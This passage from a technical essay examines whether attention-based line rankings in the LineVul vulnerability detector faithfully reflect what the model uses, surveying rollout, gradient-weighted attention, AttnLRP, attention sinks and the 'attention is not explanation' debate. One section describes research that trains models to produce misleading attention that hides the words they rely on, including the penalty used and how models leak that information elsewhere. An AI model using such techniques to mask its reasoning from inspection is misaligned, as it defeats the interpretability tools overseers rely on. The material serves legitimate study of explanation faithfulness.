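The comparison between weights and norms may be uneven. Saad and Sharma counted a pair as high-scoring if its weight exceeded 0.3, which is 30% of a token's total attention. They rescaled the norms to run from 0 to 1 and seem to have used the same cut-off, which would then mean 30% of the largest norm. The two rules could select very different numbers of pairs. Agreement with syntax is also different from faithfulness, and this CodeBERT had not been fine-tuned on vulnerabilities.

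LineVul could easily adopt the correction by multiplying each first-layer weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Summing these products over heads would still ignore the vectors' directions. If one head adds a vector for `strcpy` and another adds its opposite, the two cancel, but their lengths still add up. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add the vectors from all heads before measuring the length. In the first layer, even this version would reflect almost no context. It also measures how much one token changes another token's vector, and that change may not affect the classifier's prediction.

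### Different weights, same output

A second difficulty is that different attention weights can produce the same output when they are combined with the value vectors. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes this mathematically. Suppose that each value is a single number and that three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. A head outputs 2 if its weights are all one third, but also if they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The rest of the network receives the same number each time, so the difference in weights cannot affect it, even though the middle token ranks first in the second case and last in the third.

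Real value vectors have 64 components, which constrain the weights more, but functions have many tokens. Brunner and colleagues prove that once an input has more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights generally give the same output, even if the weights must be positive and sum to 1. For a function that fills LineVul's 512-token window, each row of weights could shift in at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions without changing the head's output.

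Their remedy, effective attention, removes the part of each row that has no effect on the output. In the three-token example, all three sets of weights reduce to the same effective weights, 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These don't sum to 1, and effective weights can also be negative. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, BERT's effective and ordinary attention were identical up to 64 tokens, then differed more as passages grew longer. The large weights on separators in the middle layers almost entirely disappeared in effective attention.

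*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this proof takes the attention weights as given and ignores how a head produces them. A head can produce only the weights that its queries and keys allow, and the paper finds that whether those weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the keys. This narrows the result, but part of a row of weights can still be irrelevant to the output even if the head could not have produced any other row. LineVul includes that part in its line scores.

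### Vectors that hold more than their own token

Each layer adds the output of attention to each token's input vector through a residual connection. The vector at the position of `strcpy` therefore keeps some of its original content while attention adds information from other tokens. In later layers, a high attention weight on that position could mean that the network is using information about `strcpy` itself or information that earlier layers added from other tokens.

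Brunner and colleagues estimated how far this mixing goes in BERT. For each position, they measured how sensitive its vector was to every input token and converted the results to shares. The median share of a position's own token was 31% after the first layer, 14% after the sixth and 11% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30% of positions. Most vectors could still be used to identify their original tokens, since a linear transformation recovered the right one for 93% of positions in the last layer.

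First-layer weights avoid this problem, but they cover only the first of twelve rounds of mixing. To follow information through all the rounds, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two methods, attention rollout and attention flow. Both start by averaging the heads of each layer into one matrix $W$ and making room for the residual connection:

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

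$I$ is the identity matrix, in which each token attends only to itself. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of successive layers, which gives $A_2A_1$ for two layers.

Take a network with two layers and three tokens: the start token, `strcpy` and `buf`, in that order. In the second layer, the start token gives them weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so it appears to take eight times as much from `strcpy` as from `buf`. With the residual connection, the start token's row becomes 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05. Suppose that the adjusted matrix for the first layer is

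$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.6&0.3\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row shows that `strcpy` has already taken 0.3 of its content from `buf`. Rollout adds up all the routes from `buf` to the start token:

$$0.55\times0.1+0.4\times0.3+0.05\times0.8=0.215$$

More than half of this total comes through `strcpy`. The same calculation gives 0.30 for `strcpy` and 0.485 for the start token, so the ratio of `strcpy` to `buf` falls from 8:1 to about 1.4:1.

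Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from a token to the start token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For `buf`, the three routes carry 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05, for a total of 0.45. For `strcpy`, they carry 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05, for a total of 0.55. With more layers, routes share pipes, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

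Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer network that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the result with the attention scores. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences, using the start token's row in each layer:

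| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow do far better than raw attention in the last layer, but raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as either, which is encouraging for LineVul.

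That figure is an unreliable guide to LineVul, because LineVul adds up the rows of all tokens rather than reading the start token's row, and because verb agreement usually depends on a single noun. Abnar and Zuidema also tried a model more like LineVul, a pre-trained DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For this model, they compared the scores only with gradients, on 100 examples. No method had a correlation above 0.14 in any layer they report.

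Rollout also relies on rough assumptions. It weights the residual connection and attention equally everywhere, although a head that attends to short vectors has very little effect. It leaves out the feed-forward networks and averages the heads as if they were equally important. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to regression models, therefore limits its claims to propagation through attention and doesn't use rollout to describe how the vectors actually change.

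### One set of weights for two verdicts

Because attention weights don't depend on the classifier's output, they give the same explanation for the 93% probability that `save_name` is vulnerable as for the 7% probability that it is safe. Rollout has the same limitation. A length check added to the function could receive a lot of attention because it makes the function look safe, and the ranking would then list it as a suspicious line.

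Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, address this by using gradients to find out which way each attention weight pushes the verdict. They published a simpler version in Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For a classifier like LineVul, it works as follows:

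1. Run the network and keep the attention weights of every layer.
2. Choose a class, such as "vulnerable", and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, replace negative results with zero, and average over the heads of each layer. Call the resulting matrix $\bar{A}$.
4. Start with $R=I$. For each layer from the first to the last, replace $R$ with $R+\bar{A}R$.
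5. Read the token scores from the start token's row of $R$.

Suppose that the start token gives `strcpy` a weight of 0.4 in one head and 0.6 in another, and that the gradients for "vulnerable" are 0.5 and −0.3. The products are 0.2 and −0.18. Setting the negative product to zero and averaging gives 0.1. For "safe", the gradients of the probability have the opposite signs, so only the second head's product is positive and the average is 0.09. Averaging the attention weights alone would give 0.5 for both verdicts.

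The original 2020 version uses relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation in step 3, in place of the weights themselves. Chefer and colleagues tested it on an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as BERT. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in 50,000 images and recorded the average accuracy. If a method is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels go first and slowly when the lowest-ranked ones do:

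| Method | Highest-ranked first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99% | 45.55% |
| Rollout | 20.05% | 53.10% |
| Gradient-weighted, all layers | 17.03% | 54.16% |
| Gradient-weighted, last layer only | 18.01% | 52.43% |
| Gradient-weighted, one layer near the input | 27.33% | 37.42% |

Gradient weighting does modestly better than rollout, but the choice of layer matters much more. When applied to a single layer near the input, gradient weighting does worse than raw attention from the last layer. This counts against a ranking based on the first layer, and it is in tension with Abnar and Zuidema's result. Neither experiment used code, so the question remains open for LineVul.

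For text, Chefer and colleagues compared their scores with the passages that people had marked as decisive in film reviews. Their method also did best on this test, but agreement with human annotations measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

Like any method that uses only the gradient at the real input, gradient-weighted attention can miss something that matters. Replacing negative products with zero also discards evidence against the chosen class. The length check would score zero at best for "vulnerable", so a developer could not tell from that score that the check counted as evidence against that class.

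### AttnLRP

AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the negative evidence and covers the whole network, including the feed-forward layers. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to trace VulDeePecker's predictions back to brackets and placeholders. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards one operation at a time, dividing it among each operation's inputs until it reaches the tokens. Ideally, the total stays the same, so the token scores add up to the output score. To explain LineVul's prediction, one could start from the score for "vulnerable" minus the score for "safe".

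*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for each operation. A linear layer divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. For example, if two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a neuron with a value of 2 and a relevance of 4, they receive relevances of 6 and −2. An activation function, which transforms one number at a time, passes its relevance on unchanged. Normalisation steps count as linear layers with a fixed scale.

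Attention needs two more rules because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. When a weight multiplies a value, each receives half the relevance. Earlier versions of the method treated the weight as a constant and assigned all the relevance to the value, so they could credit `buf` for the information it supplied but not any token for causing the network to attend to `buf`.

The relevance of the weights then has to go back through the softmax. Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP's rule for this step is equivalent to multiplying each score by its gradient. If $z_i$ is the score that became weight $a_i$, and $R_i$ is the relevance of that weight, the score receives

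$$R_i^{\text{score}}=z_i\Big(R_i-a_i\sum_jR_j\Big)$$

In the earlier softmax example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for `buf`, `name` and a semicolon became weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the weight for `buf` has a relevance of 1 and the other weights have none, the three scores receive relevances of 2 × (1 − 0.67) = 0.66, 1 × (0 − 0.24) = −0.24, and 0. The score for `name` has negative relevance because a higher score would have taken attention away from `buf`. Each score is the product of a query and a key, which again each receive half of its relevance and pass it back to the tokens.

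These three numbers add up to 0.42, although the relevance going in was 1. Arras and colleagues defend the loss by pointing out that a softmax produces positive weights even when all its scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. Still, unlike with integrated gradients, the tokens' relevance scores need not add up to the model's output.

The rule for products also makes relevance depend on how a multiplication is grouped. In $(a\times b)\times c$, $c$ receives half the relevance and $a$ and $b$ a quarter each, but in $a\times(b\times c)$, $a$ receives half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that AttnLRP has this problem. It also finds that the softmax rule lowers the method's agreement with the effects of deleting tokens, which counts in favour of the older approach of treating attention weights as constants. Bakish, Zimerman and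 colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting LRP* that these methods give no relevance to the encoding of a token's position, and so lose part of the total.

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on two language models, Llama 2 and Flan-T5, and an image model. Arras and colleagues found that its advantage depended on the model. They used 29,000 sentences in which the subject determines the form of the verb, and checked how often the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens:

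| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Earlier method with constant weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |

AttnLRP performs far better than the other methods on Llama. It does no better than the plain gradient on BERT-base, whose architecture is the closest to LineVul's, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. The test assumes that a model that gets the verb right must have used the subject. That assumption is more reasonable for grammar than for vulnerabilities, because a detector can classify code correctly without relying on the flaw itself.

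### Attention sinks

The separators in BERT are examples of attention sinks, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines as tokens that receive an exceptional amount of attention but carry little information. In Llama and similar language models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

Under one common test, a token is a sink if it receives, for example, 1,000 times the average attention. No token in LineVul could meet that threshold, because in a 512-token window the attention a token receives in one head (its column sum) averages 1 and cannot exceed 512. Identifying sinks in a detector would require a lower threshold, and there is no obvious place to set it.

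The usual explanation is that sometimes no token is relevant to a head. Its weights must still sum to 1, so it places them on a token with a short value vector, which leaves the other vectors almost unchanged. Kobayashi and colleagues' norms support this explanation for BERT's separators. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) likewise found that the values of sink tokens vary much less than those of other tokens, and that a token becomes a sink because of its position rather than its meaning.

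Researchers disagree about why the first token in particular takes this role. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes it to left-to-right text generation, in which every later token can attend to the first but the first can attend only to itself. This cannot explain sinks in CodeBERT, where every token can attend to every other.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies three interacting parts of the mechanism behind the sink: a constant that the network adds to every query, the way the first layer's feed-forward network transforms the position vector, and the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink, on code as well as on prose and mathematics. CodeBERT also has learned position vectors and constants in its queries, so it could have a similar mechanism. That mechanism would take effect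 only from the second layer, because the first layer's attention comes before its feed-forward network.

*BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the first token, though a sink, holds global information that affects the output. In LineVul, the start token certainly matters, because the classifier reads its final vector. Sinks are also hard to eliminate by design. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gave its model a dedicated place for spare attention, but the first token remained the main sink in some heads.

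Saad and Sharma found that CodeBERT's special tokens received more attention on average than any category of code token. The start token's share was highest in layers 2 to 4, the end token's share peaked in layers 5 to 7, and attention then returned to the start token until layer 10. When contribution was measured by norms rather than attention weights, both tokens contributed less than identifiers or punctuation. They report that an earlier study, *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022), found instead that a BERT model pre-trained on code attended more to identifiers than to special tokens.

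LineVul's script handles the most obvious sinks by setting the scores of the special tokens to zero. This also reduces the influence of any row that gave most of its weight to those tokens, but it doesn't correct for sinks inside the code. Nearly every C statement ends in a semicolon, so if semicolons attract spare attention, almost every line's score rises, and lines with a lot of punctuation gain the most. Saad and Sharma's norms suggest that punctuation contributes more in code than the special tokens do, so some of that attention may reflect a real contribution.

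### Learning which heads to trust

LineVul's script counts the twelve heads in the first layer equally and ignores the 132 heads in the other layers. This is unlikely to reflect how much each head affects the model's output. Brunner and colleagues cite two 2019 studies that found only a small number of BERT's heads had much effect on its output.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) estimates from data how far to trust each head. The method deletes parts of many inputs, measures how the output changes, and fits one coefficient per head so that the attention weights predict those changes. If $A^{(h)}_j$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ from the position where the model produces its output, the token's score is

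$$s_j=\sum_h\theta_h A^{(h)}_j$$

Suppose that deleting `strcpy` lowers the probability of "vulnerable" by 0.30 and deleting `buf` lowers it by 0.06. One attention head gives these tokens weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and a second gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Averaging the two heads gives both tokens 0.35, so plain attention does not distinguish them. A coefficient of 0.6 for the first head and 0 for the second reproduces both deletion effects exactly. In practice, there are far more examples than heads, so the fit is approximate.

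The learned scores were about as good as those from methods that repeatedly delete tokens from every input they explain. This is some of the best evidence that attention weights contain usable information about what a model relies on. It doesn't support LineVul's equal weighting, since the method needs deletions to learn how much weight to give each head. The coefficients might also fail on code that differs from the code used for those deletions, and each detector would need its own coefficients.

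### Costs and tests of faithfulness

The table lists only tests that change the input and observe the output.

| Method | Extra computation for each function | Tests on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Lengths of the transformed vectors | None by Kobayashi and colleagues or Saad and Sharma |
| Effective attention | A matrix decomposition per head | None by Brunner and colleagues |
| Rollout | One multiplication per layer | Correlation of 0.71 with word replacement in a small grammar model |
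| Flow | A maximum-flow problem per token | Correlation of 0.70 in the same model |
| Gradient-weighted attention | One backward pass | Best of the methods compared on masked images (2020 version) |
| AttnLRP | One modified backward pass | Mixed: good results from Achtibat and colleagues, but its softmax rule lowers agreement with deletion |
| Learned coefficients | Almost none, after many deletions in advance | About as good as repeated deletion |

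Flow is the only one that requires a prohibitive amount of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the work grows with $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. With LineVul's 12 layers and 512 tokens, flow would take about three million times as much work as rollout. *AtMan* (2023) dismissed flow as impractical for large language models. It also tested rollout on a question-answering dataset, where rollout's average precision in finding the relevant text was 23.1%, compared with 73.7% for AtMan's own method of suppressing attention and watching the output. However, the models it tested generate text from left to right, and Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout needs adjusting for such models.

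The two methods that need a backward pass still take much less computation than integrated gradients, which needs many. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison because a user has to choose the baseline and the number of steps, usually without ground truth as a guide. AttnLRP avoids both choices. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to analyse the mistakes of large language models, citing its faithfulness, and other researchers have applied it to vulnerability detectors.

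Integrated gradients takes more compute than AttnLRP but can give better results. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared ways of finding which attention heads and feed-forward layers a language model needs for a task, scoring each method by how well the model performs with only the highest-ranked parts active. Integrated gradients beat AttnLRP on all ten tests, sometimes narrowly. These tests ranked network components, and the result might be different for ranking the tokens of a function.

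## Experiments that alter or remove attention weights

If a detector flagged `save_name` because of its attention to `strcpy`, moving that attention to other tokens should change the verdict. Removing `strcpy` should also affect the verdict more than removing a token with a low attention weight. Researchers began testing these two predictions on text classifiers in 2019, and their results started the dispute that Fu and Tantithamthavorn cite.

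Most of the early experiments used a simpler network than LineVul. In that network, a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, computes one vector (a hidden state) for each word. A single attention layer gives each word one weight, and a classifier receives the weighted sum of the hidden states. Because only the classifier comes after the attention layer, an experimenter can change the weights without changing the rest of the network and see how this affects the prediction.

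### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks on film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects, hospital records, questions about a text, and pairs of sentences. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance. One was the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, was the change in the prediction when the word was deleted.

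They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. This takes every pair of words and subtracts the share that two measures rank in opposite orders from the share that they rank in the same order, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The table gives averages for some of the datasets:

| Texts | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, no recurrent layer |
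|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Records of acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement is much better in the last column, which is for a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the recurrent layer lowers agreement, because it makes the hidden state for each word depend on the whole text, while a heat map shows each weight on a single word.

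Noise from the many words that hardly matter could also lower τ, but it should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out too. Those two measures generally agreed with each other better than attention did with either, with τ higher by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

In their second test, they shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. Judging by the weights, the word "waste" was largely responsible for the network's score of 0.01 (where 1 is positive) for one negative review, yet shuffling them moved the score by a median of only 0.006.

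They then searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the film review, attention could move from "waste" to "was" without any real effect on the score.

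Suppose, for example, that a BiLSTM classifies `save_name`, and that the hidden states of `strcpy`, `buf` and `name` would give the classifier scores of 3, 3 and 2.8 on their own, because the recurrent layer has spread the same information to all three. Any weighted average lies between 2.8 and 3, which corresponds to probabilities between 0.943 and 0.953, so every set of weights passes the 0.01 test. If each state instead held information only about its own token, and the scores were 6, −1 and −1, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would give a probability of 0.96. Swapping the weights of `strcpy` and `name` would reduce it to 0.60.

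Hospital records were an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are almost conclusive evidence of diabetes. A detector that treated one function name as almost conclusive evidence of a flaw might behave the same way.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers and rescaled the others to sum to 1. Some of these classifiers assign weights to whole sentences in their last attention layer, usually ten or fewer per text. Zeroing the highest sentence weight changed the predicted class in only 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, while zeroing a random one did so in about 5% at most. The sentence with the highest weight was therefore more important than average, but the predicted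 class rarely depended on it.

Redundancy explains some of this. If several sentences each show that a question is about sport, the network can lose any one of them without changing its decision. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In each of 16 networks that mixed information between words or sentences before the last attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

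Decisions changed after far fewer removals in networks that mixed only neighbouring words than in recurrent ones, and after fewer still in networks with no mixing, where attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that attention works poorly as a word score mainly when the vectors it weighs no longer represent single words.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

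Nobody's network had actually produced Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models that do produce misleading weights. They chose words that a task depends on and added a penalty to the training loss for attending to them:

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the total attention on the chosen words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is $0.69\lambda$ when those words receive half the attention and $0.01\lambda$ when they receive 1%.

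One of their models was BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and classifies from the start token, as LineVul does. They penalised the start token's attention to the chosen words and blocked attention between those words and the rest of the text, so that the other words could not pick up the information. These are the results with $\lambda=0.1$ and attention averaged over heads:

| Task | Chosen words | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy (attention), ordinary training | Accuracy (attention), with penalty |
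|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (0.01%) |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Gender words | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
| Sentiment of a review with an unrelated sentence added | The review | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (under 0.01%) |
| Graduate admission | Rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7% (2.6%) | 76.2% (under 0.1%) |

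In the third task, the model assigns almost no attention to the review but still classifies it correctly 90.9% of the time. Without the review, its accuracy would be no better than chance.

Pruthi and colleagues found two workarounds in their simpler models. A BiLSTM passed information about the gender words to neighbouring hidden states, and it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly after they set the attention on those words to zero. A model with no recurrent layer lengthened the vectors of the chosen words, so that a tiny weight multiplied a large vector. Kobayashi and colleagues' norms would reveal only the second workaround.

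These models produced misleading attention weights because their training rewarded it, which LineVul's training did not. The experiment shows that a model can rely on a word that receives little attention, but not how often this happens after ordinary training, which doesn't reward informative weights either.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but object to the experiments with alternative weights. They object partly to the definition of explanation, since some researchers require only that an explanation be plausible, not that it be faithful or unique. Alternative weights do not refute an explanation in that sense, and testing plausibility would require human judges, whom Jain and Wallace did not use.

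They also argue that attention "is not a primitive". The network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights along with all its other parameters, so weights that an experimenter inserts by hand are not weights the model would ever use. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which made them easy to find. A binary classifier reduces the weighted sum to a single number, so the 179 weights for an average film review can vary in many ways without changing that number.

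Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests of their own:

1. Replace the attention with equal weights and retrain, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
2. Train the same network from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Give the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, to see whether they help it.
4. Train a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible.

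On two news datasets, equal weights reduced F1 by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The table shows F1 for the other four:

| Network and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
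| Word by word, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In the second test, the weights were stable across starting points for SST reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

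The third test gave the most favourable result for attention. The word-by-word network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This shows that the weights pick out words that are informative about the task, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words.

The trained adversaries' success varied by dataset. On IMDb, one reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes, F1 held at 0.775 up to a divergence of about 0.41 but fell to 0.690 at 0.65. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, though less easy than Jain and Wallace's search suggested.

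They also point out that the adversaries' weights were mostly poor guides for the word-by-word network, and infer that ordinary attention learns something that adversarial attention loses. But an adversary's recurrent layer may instead have moved the useful information to the hidden states of uninformative words, which its attention then selected. The word-by-word network could not use this information because it does not receive those hidden states. In that case, the adversary would be a working model whose weights are misleading as scores for words.

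### Whether an alternative makes an explanation unfaithful

If a function contains two separate overflows and either is enough for the detector to flag it, weights concentrated on the first would give the same verdict as weights concentrated on the second. Both explanations would be incomplete but not false, since each would point to code that is sufficient for the verdict. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility but would prefer an explanation to include every plausible reason.

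The earlier example with scores of 3, 3 and 2.8 is more damaging. Moving all the weight to `name` hardly changes the verdict, because the three hidden states contain the same information. A high weight on `strcpy` therefore does not indicate whether the function name mattered more than the other two tokens. That information may well have come from `strcpy`, but the weights would not show it.

Alternative weights rule out the claim that the model reached its verdict only because it attended to particular tokens, but they do not establish that the original weights misrepresent what the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter still agree that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, attention alone does not explain how its inputs lead to its outputs.

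The weak correlation with leave-one-out is therefore better evidence of unfaithfulness than the alternative weights are, because it compares the model's own weights with the effect of deleting words. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports an objection by Neely and colleagues that agreement with another method is a valid test only if that method is close to ideal, and that many attribution methods agree poorly with each other. This objection is stronger against gradients than against leave-one-out, which measures an effect on the output directly. However, deleting a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Deleting `buf` from line 4 of `save_name` leaves `strcpy(, name)`, which isn't valid C, and a detector might react to the broken syntax.

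### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that the answer depends on the task. When a network classifies a single text, each weight depends on that word's hidden state and on fixed parameters. The attention layer then works like a gate that turns some states up and others down. When there are two texts, the weights on one also depend on the other. They compared the effect of changing the weights in both kinds of task, and in translation:

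| Task | Original score | Equal weights in training and use | Weights shuffled in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7% | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7% | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 BLEU | −10.4 | −29.7 |

People who checked the three words with the highest attention weights usually found them relevant, both in film reviews and in question answering. After the weights were shuffled, 84% of the sampled review predictions were still correct, compared with 24% of the answers to questions.

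Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention does reflect the model's reasoning in tasks with two texts, but the architecture suggests a more limited conclusion. In their basic sentence-pair network, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence, and the second sentence can affect the result only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes all information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three answers. This shows that the network needs attention, but not that the words with the highest weights mattered most.

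The gate argument does not apply to LineVul, even though classifying a function as vulnerable or safe is a task with one text. LineVul uses self-attention, in which a token's weights also depend on the other tokens. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of a fine-tuned BERT, its accuracy fell substantially even on tasks with a single text.

### From one attention layer to 144 heads

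The finding that shuffling attention weights has little effect on predictions thus applies least well to transformers. Shuffling LineVul's weights would probably damage its predictions. That would show that its 144 heads matter collectively, but not whether summing the weights of twelve of them identifies the tokens that mattered.

Mixing is also a problem in LineVul's later layers, because their vectors already combine many tokens. The first layer avoids this problem, so it resembles the networks without a recurrent layer, where Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed much better with gradients. But in those networks the weighted sum goes directly to the classifier, while in LineVul it first passes through eleven more layers.

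Pruthi and colleagues' result applies most directly to LineVul because one of their models has the same layout. However, the result concerns the start token's attention, while LineVul's ranking sums the attention of all tokens.

Changing a single weight in isolation is also harder in a transformer. A change in the first layer alters the vectors that later layers use to compute their queries and keys, so the weights of the 132 heads in those layers change too. Bastings and Filippova report an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can change it while keeping all other variables constant. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-headed attention, self-attention and lower layers might behave differently from the single layers they tested.

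Removing whole heads is a cruder intervention, but it can be applied to any transformer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes two such studies from 2019. Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the highest average weights were not always the most important for performance. Voita and colleagues found that heads giving high weights to adjacent tokens were among the least important, while some with lower average weights were essential for rare words. Both findings are evidence against treating heads equally, as LineVul does when it sums their weights.

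### Tests on transformers since 2025

Recent experiments have mostly used language models that generate text. *Noiser* (2025) compared attribution methods on six of them, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are the average faithfulness scores (higher is better):

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | −0.04 |
| Rollout | −0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 |
| SHAP | 0.48 |
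| DeepLIFT | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 |

Scores varied widely between the models included in these averages. Rollout scored 0.46 on a 2-billion-parameter model and −0.36 on a larger model from the same family. Last-layer attention was more consistent and never scored above 0.15.

Faithfulness scores can be unfair to some attribution methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a common type of test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less and the method looks better. Raw attention weights would have the opposite problem, because each row sums to 1 and would keep only one token on average, however long the input. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that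 every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

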